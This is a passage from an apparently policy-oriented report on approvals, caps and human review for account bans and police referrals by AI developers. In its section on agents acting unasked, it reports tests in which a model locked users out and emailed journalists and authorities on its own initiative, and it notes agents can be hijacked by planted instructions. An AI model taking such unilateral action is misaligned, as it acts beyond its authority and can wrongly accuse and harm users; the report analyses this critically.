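The EU's AI Act requires human approval in advance in a few cases involving remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(3) has required police to get prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority for each use of live face recognition in public places. The court or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. In a justified emergency the police may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The police also may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

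Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification by one of these systems until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national law may waive the need for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. A wrong match can do the most harm in those settings, so the exception could remove much of the rule's value.

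Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded footage for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. Police must ask a judicial or administrative authority for permission in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Here too, they may not rely on the match alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. A force that arrested a man only because software matched his face to a shop's camera footage would presumably break this rule.

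The EU postponed Articles 14(5) and 26(10), which now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

None of these rules governs a chatbot account, but a company could copy most of their design. Someone outside the investigation gives consent, there is a fast route for emergencies, and a refusal undoes what the police have already done. A company should not copy the 24- and 48-hour limits, because they are only deadlines for requesting consent, and a slow authority can leave an emergency measure running for much longer. It would be safer for the measure itself to expire.

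### An authorisation table

The table below extends this design to every level of severity. It combines the rules above with the evidence thresholds discussed earlier, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. The approver is always someone other than the proposer. The exact periods are judgement calls, and a company with good reasons could choose others.

| Measure | Who proposes | Who approves | Approvers needed | Lasts without renewal | If nobody answers |
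|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software | Nobody | None | 90 days on the user's record | No answer needed |
| Rate limit | Software | Nobody | None | 24 hours | The limit ends |
| Emergency pause | Software or the analyst on duty | Another analyst, after it starts | One, to renew it | 24 hours, with one renewal | Access returns, but filters still block the risky kind of request |
| Suspension | An analyst | A second analyst | One; two for a whole organisation | 7 days | No suspension |
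| Permanent ban | An analyst | A senior reviewer from another team | One; two for a whole organisation | No expiry, but a fresh review after a year if the user asks | No ban, and any suspension runs out |
| Referral to police | An analyst | A lawyer and a senior safety manager | Two | Approval lapses if unused for 48 hours | A named executive gets the request; the company sends nothing meanwhile |
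| Loss of a benefit or job | A caseworker or manager | A senior person outside the case | One | One month for a stopped benefit; a dismissal has no expiry | Payments or employment continue |
| Arrest | A police officer | A judge, where the law requires a warrant | One | As long as the warrant allows | No arrest, outside legal emergency powers |
| Lethal force | Military staff | The legally responsible commander, with a lawyer's advice | At least one | One attack within a stated period | No attack |

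The table omits reports that companies must make by law, such as those on child abuse images in the United States. It also omits the details of military approval chains, which vary too much to show in one row.

On Pike's third evening, the software could pause her account at once and send her and her firm a question about the client. An analyst would then have a day to read the file. If the hospital's letter arrived, the pause would end. If the analyst came to suspect a crime, a colleague could renew the pause for another day while they considered a suspension. If the analyst were ill and nobody covered the shift, Pike would get her account back the following evening. The model would still refuse to help rebuild the part of the malware that spreads.

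When a pause runs out without a review, the account probably belongs to an innocent person, because more than nine in ten accounts flagged by the example detector in the previous section do, and nobody has learned anything new about them since. If the pause lasted until someone reviewed it, a company could save money by employing too few reviewers, and people like Pike would be left without their accounts. It will bother some people that the same neglect would give a ransomware author his account back, but the filter that stays in place limits what he can do with it. He could also have opened a new account during the pause, so an indefinite pause protects people less than it seems to.

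Approval is often criticised as too slow, which is a good reason to let software impose a short pause without it. An extortion group can copy a company's files within hours of breaking in, and a weekly committee may not meet until days later. Slowness is a weak reason to skip approval for bans, because the pause already stops the attacker while the approver decides.

The staff time required is a more serious objection. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 950,000 hours, or roughly a thousand people working full time. That is too much work for accounts that a script opened the same morning. For new, unpaid accounts with no history, one person could approve a batch after checking a random sample. If the reviewer checks 300 accounts and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. But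 an error rate of 1% across 63,000 bans would still mean 630 people wrongly banned each day, so batch approval is unsuitable for accounts that people have paid for or worked in for years.

The number of people affected also matters. The table requires a second approver when the target is an organisation, because action against it can affect people who had nothing to do with the malware, such as most of Pike's colleagues.

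### Keeping proposal and approval apart

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes an action may not also approve it. Businesses have long used it against fraud, for instance by stopping the clerk who enters an invoice from also paying it. In enforcement it protects people from mistakes and from employees with a grudge. In November 2017 a Twitter worker on his last day deactivated President Donald Trump's account, which was offline for 11 minutes. Ordinary users were no better protected from him than the president was.

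The person who proposes a ban and the person who approves it need to be independent in practice. An analyst who reports to the proposer, or whose bonus depends on the number of bans, is a poor approver. How often even a good approver notices a mistake is a separate question that requires evidence about human review.

An AI model should not be the only approver of a serious measure. Using a second model as the approver formally satisfies the rule, but a second automated check of the same conversation adds little evidence, as calculated earlier, and a second copy of the same model would add even less. A model can reasonably check that the file is complete before a person sees it. It can also be allowed to stop an action, because its mistakes will then mostly leave things as they were.

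Credentials enforce the rule by limiting what software can do. A credential is a digital key that lets a program do something, such as read a log or close an account. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the access its task requires. Many companies will be tempted to give an enforcement agent an administrator's key instead, because then everything works the first time. Least privilege is the first of ten principles for managing agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international document on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The list also includes traceable identity, human oversight and interruptibility, which is the ability to stop an agent while it is working.

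For account enforcement, this could work as follows:

1. The detection agent can read conversations and flags, but cannot change any account.
2. It files a proposal that names one account, one measure, the evidence and an end date.
3. A person approves that exact proposal, and the system attaches a digital signature to it.
4. A small conventional program, with no AI in it, checks that the signature is valid, that the approver is not the proposer, and that the measure has the number of approvals it needs. Only this program holds the key that changes accounts.
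5. When the end date arrives, the same program lifts the measure unless it has received a new approval.

The program would accept an unsigned proposal for an emergency pause, but only once per incident, and the pause could last no more than 24 hours. Without the once-per-incident limit, the detection agent could keep someone out for a month by filing thirty emergency proposals in a row.

Tying each approval to one account number also makes it harder for an agent to change the wrong customer's account, as agents did in the test described earlier. An agent with a key to every account can make that mistake even after a correct proposal is approved. If the key works only for the approved account, the mistake has to be in the proposal, where the approver has a chance to see it.

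Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, and access tends to spread when they do. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that an agent may never pass on more authority than it has, and that any authority it passes on should have a limited scope, an expiry date and a way to revoke it. An agent allowed only to pause one account for a day could let a helper do the same, but could not let it ban anyone. The paper proposes an architecture without test results, so it offers no evidence yet that these limits hold up in practice. It also notes that checking an agent's final output can come too late, because the agent may already have changed something along the way. This is a good reason to build the limits into the agent's access credentials.

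### Caps on bulk actions

Even perfect control over individual approvals does not protect people from a fault that affects thousands of accounts at once. OpenAI had such a fault on 5 June 2026. According to the timeline in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), the company began investigating a problem with logins and its Codex coding tools at 13:26 UTC, and at 15:19 it announced that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended".

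OpenAI marked the incident as resolved at 16:09 but kept posting updates for another five hours, according to the copy in IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). At 19:09 the company reported that it had restored access and was repairing the damage to subscriptions and credits. At 21:19 it was still finding more affected users. The closing summary in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) confirms that OpenAI restored the wrongly suspended accounts and emailed their users, and classes the incident as "minor". The updates don't give the number of accounts or a specific cause.

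Without knowing the cause, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a cap would have caught this fault. Caps are still useful in general, because they respond to the number of actions, whatever the cause. Suppose a service normally suspends 2,500 accounts an hour, and a faulty rule starts suspending another 1,000 a minute. If staff take 113 minutes to understand the problem, as long as OpenAI took to announce its own fault, the rule wrongly suspends 113,000 accounts. A cap of 5,000 suspensions an hour would stop it after about five minutes.

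When the program reaches its cap on actions against accounts, it should stop taking them and alert a person. Filters can keep blocking dangerous requests so that the service still has some protection. Raising the cap should require the consent of someone who did not write the rule that led the program to reach it.

A criminal could get around a cap by opening many junk accounts to use up the day's suspensions and protect his real ones. Counting new, unpaid accounts separately from established ones makes that harder. A slow fault can also stay below any overall cap. The Discord bug mentioned earlier banned only about 130 people a day, which would be hard to see among the normal bans of a large service. A cap for each rule is more likely to expose such a fault, because a jump from five bans a day to 130 is easier to see within a single rule. A company could also halt any rule whose bans it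 keeps reversing on appeal.

Every bulk action should carry a label that lets staff reverse the whole batch in one step. OpenAI was still finding affected users five hours after it declared the incident resolved, which suggests that the mistaken suspensions were not easy to tell apart from the intended ones.

One user, rvarella, claims to have been affected by that gap. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella reports getting a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of an appeal. OpenAI's support staff confirmed in the thread that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but later told rvarella that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and that the outcome was unchanged. The ban may have been an ordinary one that happened on the same day as the mistaken ones, and the claim that it was wrongful is only an allegation.

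The same applies to later waves of mistaken suspensions that people describe only on user forums. OpenAI has confirmed a different error from later that month, which wrongly cancelled a small number of users' subscriptions. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) shows that the error took about ten hours to fix. Nobody had accused these users of anything, but a program had again taken something away by mistake, so billing systems should have caps too.

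### Agents that act against someone unasked

Companies set up the systems described so far to enforce their rules. An agent that a customer is using for some other job might also decide to act against someone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes this happening in tests. Testers put the model in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it a command line, and told it something like "take initiative". The model frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems it could reach and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it found plans to falsify safety data from a drug trial and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

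These scenarios were artificial and used unusual instructions, so they do not show how often models intervene in ordinary use. Anthropic noted that earlier models had also intervened, though less readily. It thought such intervention might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested agents from several developers on staged cases of misconduct. How often they reported the misconduct to outsiders varied widely between model families. Agents reported substantially more often when their instructions nudged them to act morally, and less often when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. An agent's reports are a poor guide to who has done wrong if its decision to report a company to the authorities depends on a sentence about ethics in its instructions.

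Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since published rules against this behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, bars them from making the enforcement of laws or morality a goal of their own, and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle, once the model has exhausted other options. But it asks Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement is not good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns in the conversation or decline to continue.

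There is a serious argument for letting a model report crimes. An agent that handles a company's documents may be the only witness to a crime that could kill people, such as falsifying trial data. Large frauds have traditionally needed the cooperation of many employees, any of whom might report the fraud. If a company replaces those employees with agents that never report anything, it removes this informal check on crime. A human accountant who stayed silent about the same documents might be blamed.

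Part of this argument supports refusal more than reporting. An agent that declines to falsify the data restores some of the old check without accusing anyone. But refusal does not help the patients if somebody falsified the data last year, and then a rule against reporting has a real downside.

The arguments on the other side seem stronger at present, in large part because so few office tasks involve a serious crime. Suppose agents carry out 50 million office tasks a year, and 500 of them involve a serious crime. If the agents report 80% of the crimes and wrongly report only 1 in 10,000 innocent tasks, they will send 400 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones. About 93% of the reports would then accuse innocent people, and investigators would soon learn to ignore them.

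An agent is also easy to deceive, because it works from the files someone gave it and usually cannot go and ask people what they mean. Hidden instructions in a document can hijack an agent, which is called prompt injection, and Bengio and colleagues list defences against it among the research priorities. A person who wanted a rival investigated might only need to send the rival's agent a forged invoice. Nobody can cross-examine the agent about its report afterwards, and it loses nothing if the report is false.

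The agent in these tests also broke every authorisation rule above. It gathered the evidence, decided that someone was guilty and carried out the penalty, with no approver and no expiry date. If it locks out an EU resident, the lockout could well be a solely automated decision under Article 22, with none of the three exceptions to justify it.

It makes sense to let agents raise an alarm inside the organisation and leave any action to people. The agent would stop the task, save what it found and notify someone whose job is to receive such messages. This fits the finding that agents report to outsiders less when they have a clear workflow. But the person who receives the message may be the criminal, so it should go to someone outside the user's own line of management, such as a compliance officer or the board's audit committee. A small firm may have nobody like that, and if the firm's owner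 is the fraudster, an internal channel will achieve nothing. Sending the alarm to the AI developer would solve that problem, but the developer would then receive its customers' confidential files based only on a model's suspicion.

Permissions should back up the published rules, since training makes a behaviour less likely but not impossible. An agent without the credentials to disable accounts cannot lock anyone out. Email is harder to restrict because many agents need it, but a company can require a person's approval before an agent writes to an outside address for the first time.

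Some unprompted actions are mild enough to leave to the model. Since August 2025 Anthropic has let some Claude models end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, as a last resort. The user can start a new conversation straight away and the account is unaffected, so a mistake by the model wastes about a minute of the user's time.

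## Whether human review catches mistakes

A second person's approval protects people only if that person notices mistakes. On 18 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American money-transfer company. In the notice, which appears in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" that broke the usage policy. It said staff had reviewed the signals "to validate our system's findings", but didn't say which rule or conversations were at issue.

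Belo appealed through a web form, and its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X. More than 15 hours after his first post went viral, he announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts. According to Mint, Anthropic emailed to say that it had investigated the appeal and to apologise for the inconvenience. It was Molina who called the episode a "false positive".

If Molina is right, someone looked at the evidence against a legitimate company and approved cutting off its whole staff, and a second review reversed the decision within a day or so. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the first reviewer read any conversations or only a list of scores, or how long the review took.

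### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to work out when a person overseeing an AI system can reduce its risks. They argue that the person needs four things:

- Causal power, meaning that the reviewer can stop the action or undo it. A button that files an objection while the ban goes ahead is what they call a pseudo-option.
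- Epistemic access, meaning that the reviewer knows enough about the case, the system and the available choices to tell when to step in.
- Self-control, meaning that the reviewer can make a decision and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer actually wants to prevent harm. Someone who only wants to clear the queue does not.

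Each of these is a matter of degree, and a serious shortage of one makes the others nearly useless. A company can test causal power by having a reviewer reject a proposed ban and then checking that the account still works. Epistemic access is harder to provide. Joanna Pike's reviewer would need the hospital's letter, or a way to ask for it, and enough knowledge of malware to recognise an analyst's normal work.

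Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. A company therefore can't fairly blame a reviewer for approving a bad ban if it never showed the reviewer the evidence. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash.

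Holding reviewers to account can also backfire. If they must write a report every time they overrule the software, but not when they agree with it, some will agree just to avoid writing one.

### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. The policies took three approaches. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that a person be free to overrule the software, and some required "meaningful" oversight by a person who understands the system and does not rely on it too heavily.

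Green argues that none of these works. An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Letting people overrule the software helps only if they know when to do so, and most of the research he reviews suggests they don't. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many face recognition matches to be correct as really were. As for meaningful oversight, explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces undue deference but doesn't eliminate it.

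Part of the difficulty is inherent in the reviewer's job. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, and checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also complains that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the software companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to sell and use such a system were more responsible than the officers who trusted it.

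His alternative is "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm is suitable and show by experiment that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start without approval. An AI developer could copy the first stage by testing its reviewers on known mistakes before it turns on a new ban rule. The second stage has no obvious equivalent in a private company, although a regulator or an outside board could do part of the review.

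There are good replies to Green. Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed and cite cases where human operators caught a machine's errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found undue deference in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Undue deference was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real work.

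Bans may also be easier to review than the decisions Green discusses. A judge who sees a risk score has to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can look up. Someone reviewing a ban is mostly checking what has already happened. A reviewer who opened the images in the Discord case would have seen chessboards. This argument is weaker in Pike's case, because her messages do show her rebuilding ransomware, and the mistake is about what they mean.

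Green's argument is strongest against companies that treat having a reviewer as proof of safety. He doesn't propose removing the reviewer, and his argument doesn't show that doing so would make things better.

### What happens when people check a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may approve a ban because the software proposed it, or miss a violation because the software did not flag it.

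*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. Of the errors the researchers had planted, participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

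If ban reviewers performed like the crowd workers, who had just read a short tutorial, they would catch 82 of every 100 bans that rested on an obvious slip, but only 31 of every 100 that misapplied a rule. Trained staff should do better, but the gap between the two rates is still worrying for people like Pike, whose case depends on how the rule applies.

Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants who liked AI missed more of its errors than those who were sceptical of it.

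Soldiers in training seem to defer less than civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young civilians from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%.

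Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but they also took the test three years later, when people had much more experience of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. They count only people who switched answers as following advice, so the figure may include many whose first answer was already right, which makes it poor evidence that people distrust machines.

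Experts also defer to automated advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25%. The AI's advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and led them to abandon a correct judgement in the other 38. The difference could be due to chance, but the advice clearly didn't help much on this question.

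A reviewer can also disagree with the software often and still be a poor check on it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from a fair AI and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases and were no more likely to reject it when the AI discriminated.

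One explanation is selective override, in which people reject the machine's advice only when it conflicts with their own preferences. Green cites American studies in which judges with access to risk scores were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. In account enforcement, a reviewer might give the benefit of the doubt to a well-known company with a fluent appeal but not to a freelancer writing in a second language.

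Some people are good at this work, though. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, mentions a study in which a subset of judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. A company that measures its reviewers' performance could find out which of them do better than its automated system.

### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes, twice the time assumed earlier. Reviewing each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would take 1.9 million hours. If one person can review for 900 hours in half a year, that would require about 2,100 reviewers. Reviewing the 398,000 appeals from that period would take about 66,000 hours, or 74 reviewers.

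Ten minutes is only a guess, and software does not always make review faster. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people checking AI-made video advertisements took a median of 4.1 minutes per advertisement with an AI's findings on the screen and 2.9 minutes with the findings hidden. Pike's file, which contains three evenings of malware analysis, would take far longer.

A large AI developer could afford to have people review every case. At $20 an hour, the rate used in the advertising study, 1.9 million hours would cost $38 million, and skilled reviewers would cost several times that. The bigger problem is that most reviews would change nothing. If 1 proposed ban in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who checks six an hour will find a mistake about once every 17 hours. After a week of approving bans on spam accounts, few reviewers would still be reading closely.

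Reviewing only appeals would take 74 reviewers instead of 2,100, but it would miss everyone who doesn't know how to appeal or has given up. As Green notes about rights to human review after a decision, it also leaves it to the injured person to complain, and the harm continues until someone answers.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes. For a developer, that means reviewing a case before acting when a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. Such cases include bans on paid or long-used accounts, bans that carry an accusation such as child abuse, suspensions of whole organisations, and reports to the police. New, unpaid accounts can go through the batch approval described earlier, with individual review only if someone appeals.

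If 2% of the 11.4 million bans fell into the high-stakes group, that would be 228,000 cases. At ten minutes each, the company would need about 42 reviewers, or 84 if two people read every file. The 2% is invented, but even at 10% the company would need only about 211 reviewers to read each file once.

Belo would be in the high-stakes group. Reviewing its file would have taken two people half an hour each, while the suspension cut off more than 60 people's access for most of a day. If there was a real danger in the meantime, a short pause could have contained it.

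### Making reviewers better at it

One remedy is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the machine's score. Green, despite his doubts, cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. Sterz and colleagues note that making people think first seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, although people like the system less. Still, the cadets and the medical experts all answered first, and some of them switched to wrong answers after seeing the machine's advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so we can't tell from them how much answering first helped.

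Hiding the score is also not enough if only flagged accounts reach the queue, because reviewers will know that every account they see was flagged. The company would have to mix in some unflagged accounts so that "no violation" is a normal answer.

Planted test cases can also show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice, and a company could insert proposed bans that it knows are wrong, though it would need many of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 will contain about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A test with 40 known defects gives a much steadier figure.

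It is less certain that planted cases make reviewers more careful. Sterz and colleagues say that training that exposes people to a system's errors can help them spot such errors later. But in the emissions experiment, people whose first three AI answers were all wrong did no better on the next seven than people whose first three were all right. Planted cases are therefore more dependable for measuring reviewers than for improving them. They should include hard cases, such as a malware analyst working with a client's permission, because a test made up of easy cases like the chessboards would make all reviewers look better than they are.

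The evidence for a minimum review time is mixed. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy. After they accounted for other differences between participants, slower people caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. In the pathology experiment, the rate of wrongly abandoned judgements stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. A minimum would rule out reviews that last seconds, such as the 20-second checks on human targets described in disputed reports from Gaza, but it can't make reviewers read the file. Removing hourly quotas would probably do more good.

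A second reader helps most when the two readers work independently. If each catches 31% of rule mistakes and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 52%, provided that one objection is enough to stop the ban. In practice they will find many of the same cases difficult, so the gain will be smaller, and smaller still if the second reader knows that a colleague has already approved the ban.

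Fresh reviewers do at least find disputable decisions. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers separately judged posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their disagreements. They considered 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe. The decisions on the remaining 16.3% are worth reopening, though they are not all proven mistakes, since the researchers could be wrong too.

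Companies should also track how often reviewers disagree with the software and with each other. The raw agreement rate can mislead, because two reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time without catching any mistakes. In another of Jarmak's examples, adapted here to bans, two reviewers read 100 cases. Both approve 85, both reject 5, and they split on the other 10, so they agree 90% of the time. But each approves 90% of cases, so they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if they decided at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

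Setting a target for how often reviewers overrule the software would be a mistake. Some official guidance treats infrequent overruling as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that this rewards overruling whether or not it was right. A reviewer who approves 99% of proposals may be lazy, or the proposals may be good, and planted test cases help to distinguish the two.

### Can a second AI model do the review?

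A second model could read all 11.4 million files without losing accuracy to boredom. It could also catch errors peculiar to the first system. For example, a general-purpose model would probably have recognised Discord's chessboards. A second model is therefore useful for the millions of low-value accounts that no person will ever review individually.

A model would be less help with the difficult cases. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared 1,854 people with six AI reasoning models on pairs of social media posts, asking which post was more likely to break a content policy. People and models responded to difficulty in similar ways, judging by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Similar effort doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes, but it is a reason to doubt that cases human reviewers find hard will be easy for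 a model.

A high catch rate can also overstate how well an AI reviewer finds mistakes. In the advertising study, a model flagged 91% of the scenes that any reviewer marked as showing the product wrongly. But it flagged 70% of all scenes, so flagging the same number at random would have caught about 70% of the marked ones. Many of the reviewers' marks also came from the model, because they could accept its findings with a click. A fair test would give the model and the human reviewers the same planted cases, without showing either one the other's answers.

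A second model would be most useful for making the account holder's case, and could search the file for innocent explanations. In Pike's case, it might flag that the account belongs to a security firm and that nobody has asked about a client. A person should still approve any serious measure, if only because the model can't call the hospital and nobody can hold it responsible for a mistake.

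## When a company reports a user to the police

An AI developer that bans Joanna Pike by mistake can restore her account, but it cannot make the police forget conversations it sent them by mistake. Officers might search her home and take the laptop that holds the hospital's malware, and an apology from the developer would not oblige them to return it or delete her name from their files. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2022 that Irish police had kept files on people reported for child abuse images even after deciding that the images were legal.

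Under its policy on government data requests, OpenAI (2026) normally gives American police the content of conversations only if they have a warrant or its equivalent. The policy makes an exception for emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury, and when the company itself reports a user in such an emergency, the user loses the safeguard of having a judge look at the evidence first.

The user may not find out either. OpenAI promises to notify users before it answers a government demand, unless notice would put someone in danger. That promise doesn't cover reports the company volunteers. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, because warning a man who plans to kill his ex-girlfriend could get her killed. But it also means that a novelist who is reported for describing a murder has no chance to explain that it is fictional.

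### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She had described gun violence over several days. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, about a dozen employees read the posts. Several of them wanted to alert the authorities, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

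She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back missed it. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured.

The public learned of the June ban about ten days later, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and other outlets reported it. Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She said that human reviewers had considered a referral to the police in June but had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and had then given it to the police.

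People still dispute who made the June decision. Lawsuits described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) claim that an internal safety team recommended a referral, that company leaders vetoed it, and that the choice lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

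In either version of events, the software flagged the conversations and people read them. The failure was in the criterion for reporting users to the police, or in how someone applied it. The ban may also have made the attacker harder to monitor, because her second account started with a clean history.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter describes two changes to how the company decides on referrals:

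- A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI may refer a conversation that leaves these out if there may still be a risk of imminent violence.
- Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. They and law enforcement experts also helped to refine the criteria.

The risk must still be imminent and credible. OpenAI repeated that standard in its April statement on community safety and added that investigators use "structured criteria", which it did not list, to assess the overall risk in serious cases. The letter also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

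O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account it banned in June 2025. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because everyone now reading the file knows what happened later. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with similar ones from people who harmed nobody, and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case. If the reviewers referred the Tumbler Ridge account along with nine-tenths of the others, the new criteria would be little more than an instruction to refer everything.

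In her letter, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI was already loosening its referral criteria before the shooting. She did not mention any new review of accounts the company had already banned under the old criteria. A company that changes its referral rule should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, since those are the most likely to be decided differently.

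### Lawsuits, a bill and 200 referrals

Before the change, OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. In the third quarter of 2026 it made more than 200, an annual rate of over 800, or more than 25 times the old one. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by country and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed to including those figures.

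Families of victims filed seven lawsuits in California in April, the same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police. School staff and students who were there during the attack filed another 30 in September, according to Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia's premier said OpenAI was to blame for the new suits because it walked away from mediation, The Canadian Press reports in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI has filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

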